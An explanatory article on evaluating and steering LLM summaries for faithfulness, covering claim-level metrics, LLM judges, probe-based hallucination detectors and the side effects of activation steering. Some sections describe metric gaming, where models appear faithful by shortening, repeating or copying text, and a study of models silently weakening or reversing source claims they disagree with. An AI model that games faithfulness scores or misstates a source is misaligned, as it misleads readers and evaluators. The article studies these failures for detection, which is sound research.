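A question about a firm's head office has one answer, which a grader can check with one comparison. A four-sentence summary of a press release about the firm's move might make ten claims, about the city, the date, the number of staff and so on, and the grader must check each one against the release. Suppose the summary says the firm will move from Leeds to Bristol in March to cut costs. The cities and the month are right, but the release gives no reason for the move. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that adding a plausible cause like this can introduce an unsupported claim even when every name is correct.

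A summary with more claims is also less likely to be fully faithful to its source. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported and errors are independent, only about 60% of summaries with ten claims will contain no unsupported claim.

### Counting unsupported claims

The score depends on the unit the evaluator counts. If "to cut costs" is the only unsupported claim of the ten, the summary scores 0% when the unit is the whole text, 75% when it is the sentence and 90% when it is the single claim. FActScore, an influential method from 2023, counts single claims. *CHI* (2026) describes how it splits a biography into separate facts and checks each against Wikipedia. For a summary, the evaluator checks each fact against the source document instead.

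Most automatic measures check a summary sentence by sentence. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) describes three. AlignScore splits the source into overlapping chunks of about 350 tokens and scores each summary sentence against every chunk. It then averages the sentences' highest scores. MiniCheck makes a yes-or-no judgment of whether the source supports each summary sentence. SummaC estimates how likely each source sentence is to entail a given summary sentence, then combines the estimates.

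These procedures have predictable weaknesses. A sentence that correctly combines facts from the beginning and end of a long report may score badly on AlignScore, because no single chunk supports all of it. An average can also hide one invented sentence among nine accurate ones. *CHI* points out that a single score does not distinguish three wrong names from three wrong numbers, although they may need different remedies.

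Language models used as judges can miss hallucinations and can also flag accurate text. Huang warns that a judge may accept a claim because the source contains a similar sentence with a different date. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 73 of 138 question-answering responses that two human annotators had judged free of hallucination. When the researchers reduced these responses to their core, cutting about two-thirds of the words, the judge flagged only 32. Steering that only shortens a summary may therefore lower its measured hallucination rate without making it more accurate.

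A stricter instruction to the judge can help with borderline sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells the judge to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to reject the sentence when in doubt. This catches "to cut costs", but it probably also causes more false alarms.

### An observer that reads the finished text

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates supported from unsupported sentences. A separate "observer" model reads the source followed by the summary, and a linear probe takes the observer's residual stream at the final full stop as input. The detector does not need activations from the model that wrote the summary, so an operator could use it with a commercial model whose activations are not available.

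The researchers used three datasets:

- CNN/DailyMail has news articles with summaries of several sentences. They used 1,000 examples.
- XSum has BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They used another 1,000.
- ContraTales, which they created, has 2,000 short stories whose last sentence may contradict the first. In one, Jack has been bald for ten years and goes to the barber for a haircut.

For the news datasets, a version of GPT-4.1 replaced one sentence of each summary. The new sentence either contained only information from the article or included an invented detail.

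The probe's F1 score was 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated sentences that the probe flags. On these two datasets, the probe beat the best alternative, an attention-based detector called Lookback Lens, by 5 to 8 points. On ContraTales it scored 0.75, compared with 0.66 for word overlap, 0.55 for a check for new names and 0.48 for Lookback Lens, a lead of 9 to 27 points. The paper's overall figure of 5 to 27 points comes from these comparisons.

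The ContraTales margin is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flags everything would have an F1 score of 0.67 if half of the examples are hallucinated, as the paired design suggests. The best baseline is no better than that, and the probe is only somewhat better. A larger observer, Gemma-2-27B, raised the score to 0.84. Further training Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 correct story endings raised its score from 0.75 to 0.89 without any new hallucination labels.

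In observer models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the signal generally emerged by layers 8 to 12 and then levelled off. In Gemma-2-9B, the score on CNN/DailyMail reached 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 until layer 37. A probe trained on one news dataset worked nearly as well on the other, whereas the score for word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

O'Neill and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the gradient of the probe's score to find which components produce the signal. For a probe at layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, the MLPs in layers 7 and 8 raised the hallucination score and the MLP in layer 9 lowered it, on all three datasets. No attention head had a consistent effect. The paper calls this late-layer activity, but these layers are late only relative to the probe. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, and a probe at layer 10 cannot receive anything from later ones.

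The news scores probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. One model was prompted to write all the false sentences, so they may share a style that the probe can detect. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing on natural errors that people have verified.

### Fewer hallucinations, more repetition

The researchers then used the direction to steer Gemma-2-2B as it summarised CNN/DailyMail articles. They trained a probe on layer 10 of the same model, scaled its weights to length 1, multiplied them by an α between −60 and 60, and added the result to layer 10 once, when generation began. For each α, the model wrote 128 summaries of 50 tokens each. GPT-4.1 labelled each summary "hallucination" or "no hallucination", and a text-matching program looked for near-duplicate phrases of five or more words.

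| Steering | Hallucination rate | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Towards hallucination, α = 60 | 0.86 | below 0.05 |
| Away from hallucination, α = −60 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The direction clearly changes what the model writes, but steering away from hallucination doesn't produce good summaries. If the repetition rate is the share of summaries with repeated phrases, at most 16% of the summaries at α = −60 were free of both repetition and hallucination. The researchers did not separately measure fluency or how much of the article each summary covered.

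The probe's behaviour on ordinary text suggests why steering can make summaries repetitive. O'Neill and colleagues applied a probe from Gemma-2-9B to a million passages from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. The passages with the lowest hallucination scores consistently repeated themselves, often word for word, while the highest-scoring ones had no clear pattern. The direction may therefore partly represent whether content is new or repeated. Supported and hallucinated sentences in the training examples differ in this way, because supported sentences restate something in the article and hallucinated ones add something new. Steering against hallucination could then also steer the model away from new content and lead it to repeat the same phrase.

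The paper reports no comparison with random vectors. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, used random neurons and unrelated directions as controls. It found signals that identified wrong answers, but steering with them did not reduce the errors.

### Summaries that change the source's claim

A summary can also be unfaithful because the document conflicts with the model's stance. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair have the same wording, except that one makes a claim that matches the model's stance and the other makes the opposite claim. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, and may add a separate note of disagreement. An unfaithful summary might weaken "confirmed" to "alleges", or reverse the claim without telling the reader.

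Every model tested was less faithful to the claim it disagreed with. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 7.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 26.1 in Llama-3.1-70B. Asking Llama-3.1-70B to reason before summarising widened its gap to 40.7 points.

In Gemma-3-27B, the difference between the activations for the two versions of a document lay almost entirely along one direction at layer 30. Removing the component along that direction corrected 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries in a set of 30 documents on safety topics. In a separate test, steering along the direction raised the share of faithful summaries from 76% to 93%. Zahraei and colleagues call it an override direction, not a faithfulness direction, because one end promotes words that attribute claims to a source and the other promotes words that express contrast.

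An instruction to stay faithful had less predictable effects. Across fifteen models, the median improvement was 8.8 points, and GPT-4o gained 17.5, but five models got worse. Gemma-3-12B lost 26.3 points on one group of sensitive topics. Without the instruction, it had often reported the claim correctly and added a disclaimer, which the instruction banned. Steering's 17-point gain is similar to the largest gains from the instruction, but the tests used different models and documents, so the results don't show which method works better.

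This is the best result so far for steering summaries towards their source, but it covers only the central claim of each document. A summary can report that claim correctly and still invent a detail or leave out most of the other facts.

There is little direct evidence of how steering affects summaries. Research on changing internal activations is growing fast, and 29 of the 48 such works in Huang's survey date from 2026, but few measure faithfulness in summaries or other long texts. The two steering experiments described here each used one Gemma model and had different targets. Vectors from short-answer tests may not work as well on summaries. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors for style traits and found that their effects dropped significantly when the model had to summarise or write emails. An alternative to steering is to change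 how tokens are chosen. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses a separate entailment model during generation to estimate whether each candidate token would keep the summary faithful.

### Side effects of steering for style

There is more evidence on steering for other purposes. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. None of these vectors targets faithfulness, so the study shows how much ordinary steering damages it.

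The researchers tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarized chat conversations (the SAMSum dataset) in one sentence, news articles (NEWTS) in three and scientific papers in ten, usually for 250 documents per setting. Each steering vector was a difference in means. For sentiment, toxicity and readability, the researchers computed it from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in that property and added it in the middle to late layers, with α between −5 and 5.

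Steering changed sentiment, topic and readability as intended. Toxicity usually appeared only above α = 2, probably because safety training suppresses it, and at those values the text had often degenerated into repeated insults.

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage as steering strength increases. The model first invents facts that suit the steered property, and later repeats words associated with it. One of the summarized articles was about the airline Finnair, which had claimed not to fly over Ukraine after the loss of flight MH17. Llama-3.2-1B's unsteered summary said that critics had forced the airline to retract the claim. At α = 1.5 towards positive sentiment, the summary said that people had praised Finnair for reassuring passengers.

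A larger model makes subtler additions. Qwen3-32B summarised a chat in which John complains about work and arranges drinks with Cassandra. With α = −1 on the sentiment vector, it added that the plan "barely offsets his sense of helplessness". This addition is fluent but hard to score, because it interprets John's mood without contradicting anything he wrote.

GPT-5 mini rated 250 summaries at each steering strength from 0 to 1 to measure how much steering damaged them. The simplicity ratings indicate that this was the readability vector, with positive α making the text simpler.

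| α | Faithfulness | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The paper warns of substantial damage at strengths above 2, but when steering for readability, damage begins between 1 and 1.5. Raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 hardly makes the text simpler (0.92 to 0.94), while fluency falls from 0.93 to 0.69. Fluency also falls faster than faithfulness, so invented content may not appear before repetition in this case. Braun and colleagues found that steering for sentiment, which concerns the content of a summary, causes more invention than steering for style.

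Human readers counted contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting. Llama-3.2-1B had 4 without steering. Steering for sentiment raised this to 10 at α = −1.5 and 9 at α = 1.5, and steering for readability raised it to 7 and 5. Llama-3.1-8B had 1 without steering, and 3 and 4 with sentiment steering. The larger model had fewer contradictions at every setting, but its count rose by a larger factor. With 25 summaries, a change from 1 to 4 could easily be chance. The count also may not include invented details that don't contradict the article.

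### Prompting, steering and both

Braun and colleagues also prompted the model for each property, for example by telling it to emphasise positive outcomes. The next table gives average sentiment for Llama-3.2-1B on news articles, on a scale from −1 to 1. With a neutral prompt and no steering, the average is −0.08.

| Method | More negative | More positive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −0.30 | 0.27 |
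| Steering, strength 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Steering, strength 2 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

In this small model, steering had a stronger effect than prompting only at strength 2, where text quality was at risk. Prompting was better at making the text more complex, and the two methods were about equally good at making it simpler. In larger models, prompting and steering had similar effects overall. Prompting hardly changed text quality in any of the tests.

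Combining steering with prompting gave the most control. In Gemma-3-12B, steering at α = 0.5 with a matching prompt moved sentiment about as far as α = 1.5 without one, to roughly 0.5 in either direction. At strengths above 1, the combination damaged summaries more than steering alone did, so its advantage is that it allows a lower α. A developer who wants cheerful or simple summaries should therefore start with a prompt and add weak steering only if the prompt isn't enough.

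The researchers also tried skipping the vector at any token where the activation already lay further along the direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the intended effect.

### Being faithful by saying less

A model can avoid unsupported claims by making fewer claims, repeating a safe one or copying sentences from the source. The table compares four hypothetical summaries of an article that contains ten facts a reader needs.

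| Summary | Claims | Supported claims | Supported share | Needed facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 6 | 75% | 6 of 10 |
| Very short | 3 | 3 | 100% | 3 of 10 |
| Repetitive | 4 | 4 | 100% | 1 of 10 |
| Copied opening | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 of 10 |

The ordinary summary gives the reader the most facts but has the lowest fraction of supported claims. Because a model can raise this fraction by dropping difficult statements, Huang separates it from the number of supported claims. The repetitive summary shows that repetition can inflate that number, unless the evaluator counts a repeated claim once.

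The easiest warning sign to measure is a drop in length. ContextFocus, for example, halved the length of Llama's answers, and a similar change in a summary could remove many facts. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used activation probes to train a model to hallucinate less in long answers, and counted checkable claims to see whether the answers lost content. The average fell from 63.6 to 59.1 per answer, or about 7%. The model therefore did not drastically reduce how much it said, but the count does not show whether the missing claims were true or false.

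An evaluator can answer that question directly by comparing the summary with a list of the facts it should contain. If people can't write such a list for each document, the evaluator can use a human-written summary instead. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases the two summaries share, and BERTScore measures how similar they are in meaning. Both are rough guides, since a good summary may select different facts from the human-written one. The list should include facts from all parts of the document, because *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) reports that models may summarise the beginning and end more faithfully than the middle.

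Word overlap exposes copying. For a source *X* and a summary *Y*, O'Neill and colleagues define novelty as

ν = 1 − |phrases(*Y*) ∩ phrases(*X*)| / |phrases(*Y*)|,

where the phrases are runs of one, two or three words. If 18 of a summary's 20 three-word phrases also occur in the article, ν is 0.1. Copying is acceptable when users want quotations, but a sharp drop in ν after steering means that some of the gain in faithfulness came from copying. Repetition needs a separate measure, such as the share of two-word phrases in the summary that are distinct.

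A comparison of two programs that edit drafts to fit retrieved evidence shows that a gain in faithfulness can come with a loss of coverage. In figures that Huang reproduces from a 2023 study, the editor EFEC raised the score for support by 12.9 points on drafts about Natural Questions but fully preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases. The other editor, RARR, raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%.

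Some omissions make a summary misleading. If a press release announces a move to Bristol "subject to approval by shareholders", a summary that drops the condition still has the right names and dates, and most of its words appear in the source. A lenient judge may pass it, and its length will barely change. The list of required facts should therefore include conditions, dates and degrees of certainty as separate items, so that leaving one out lowers the coverage score.
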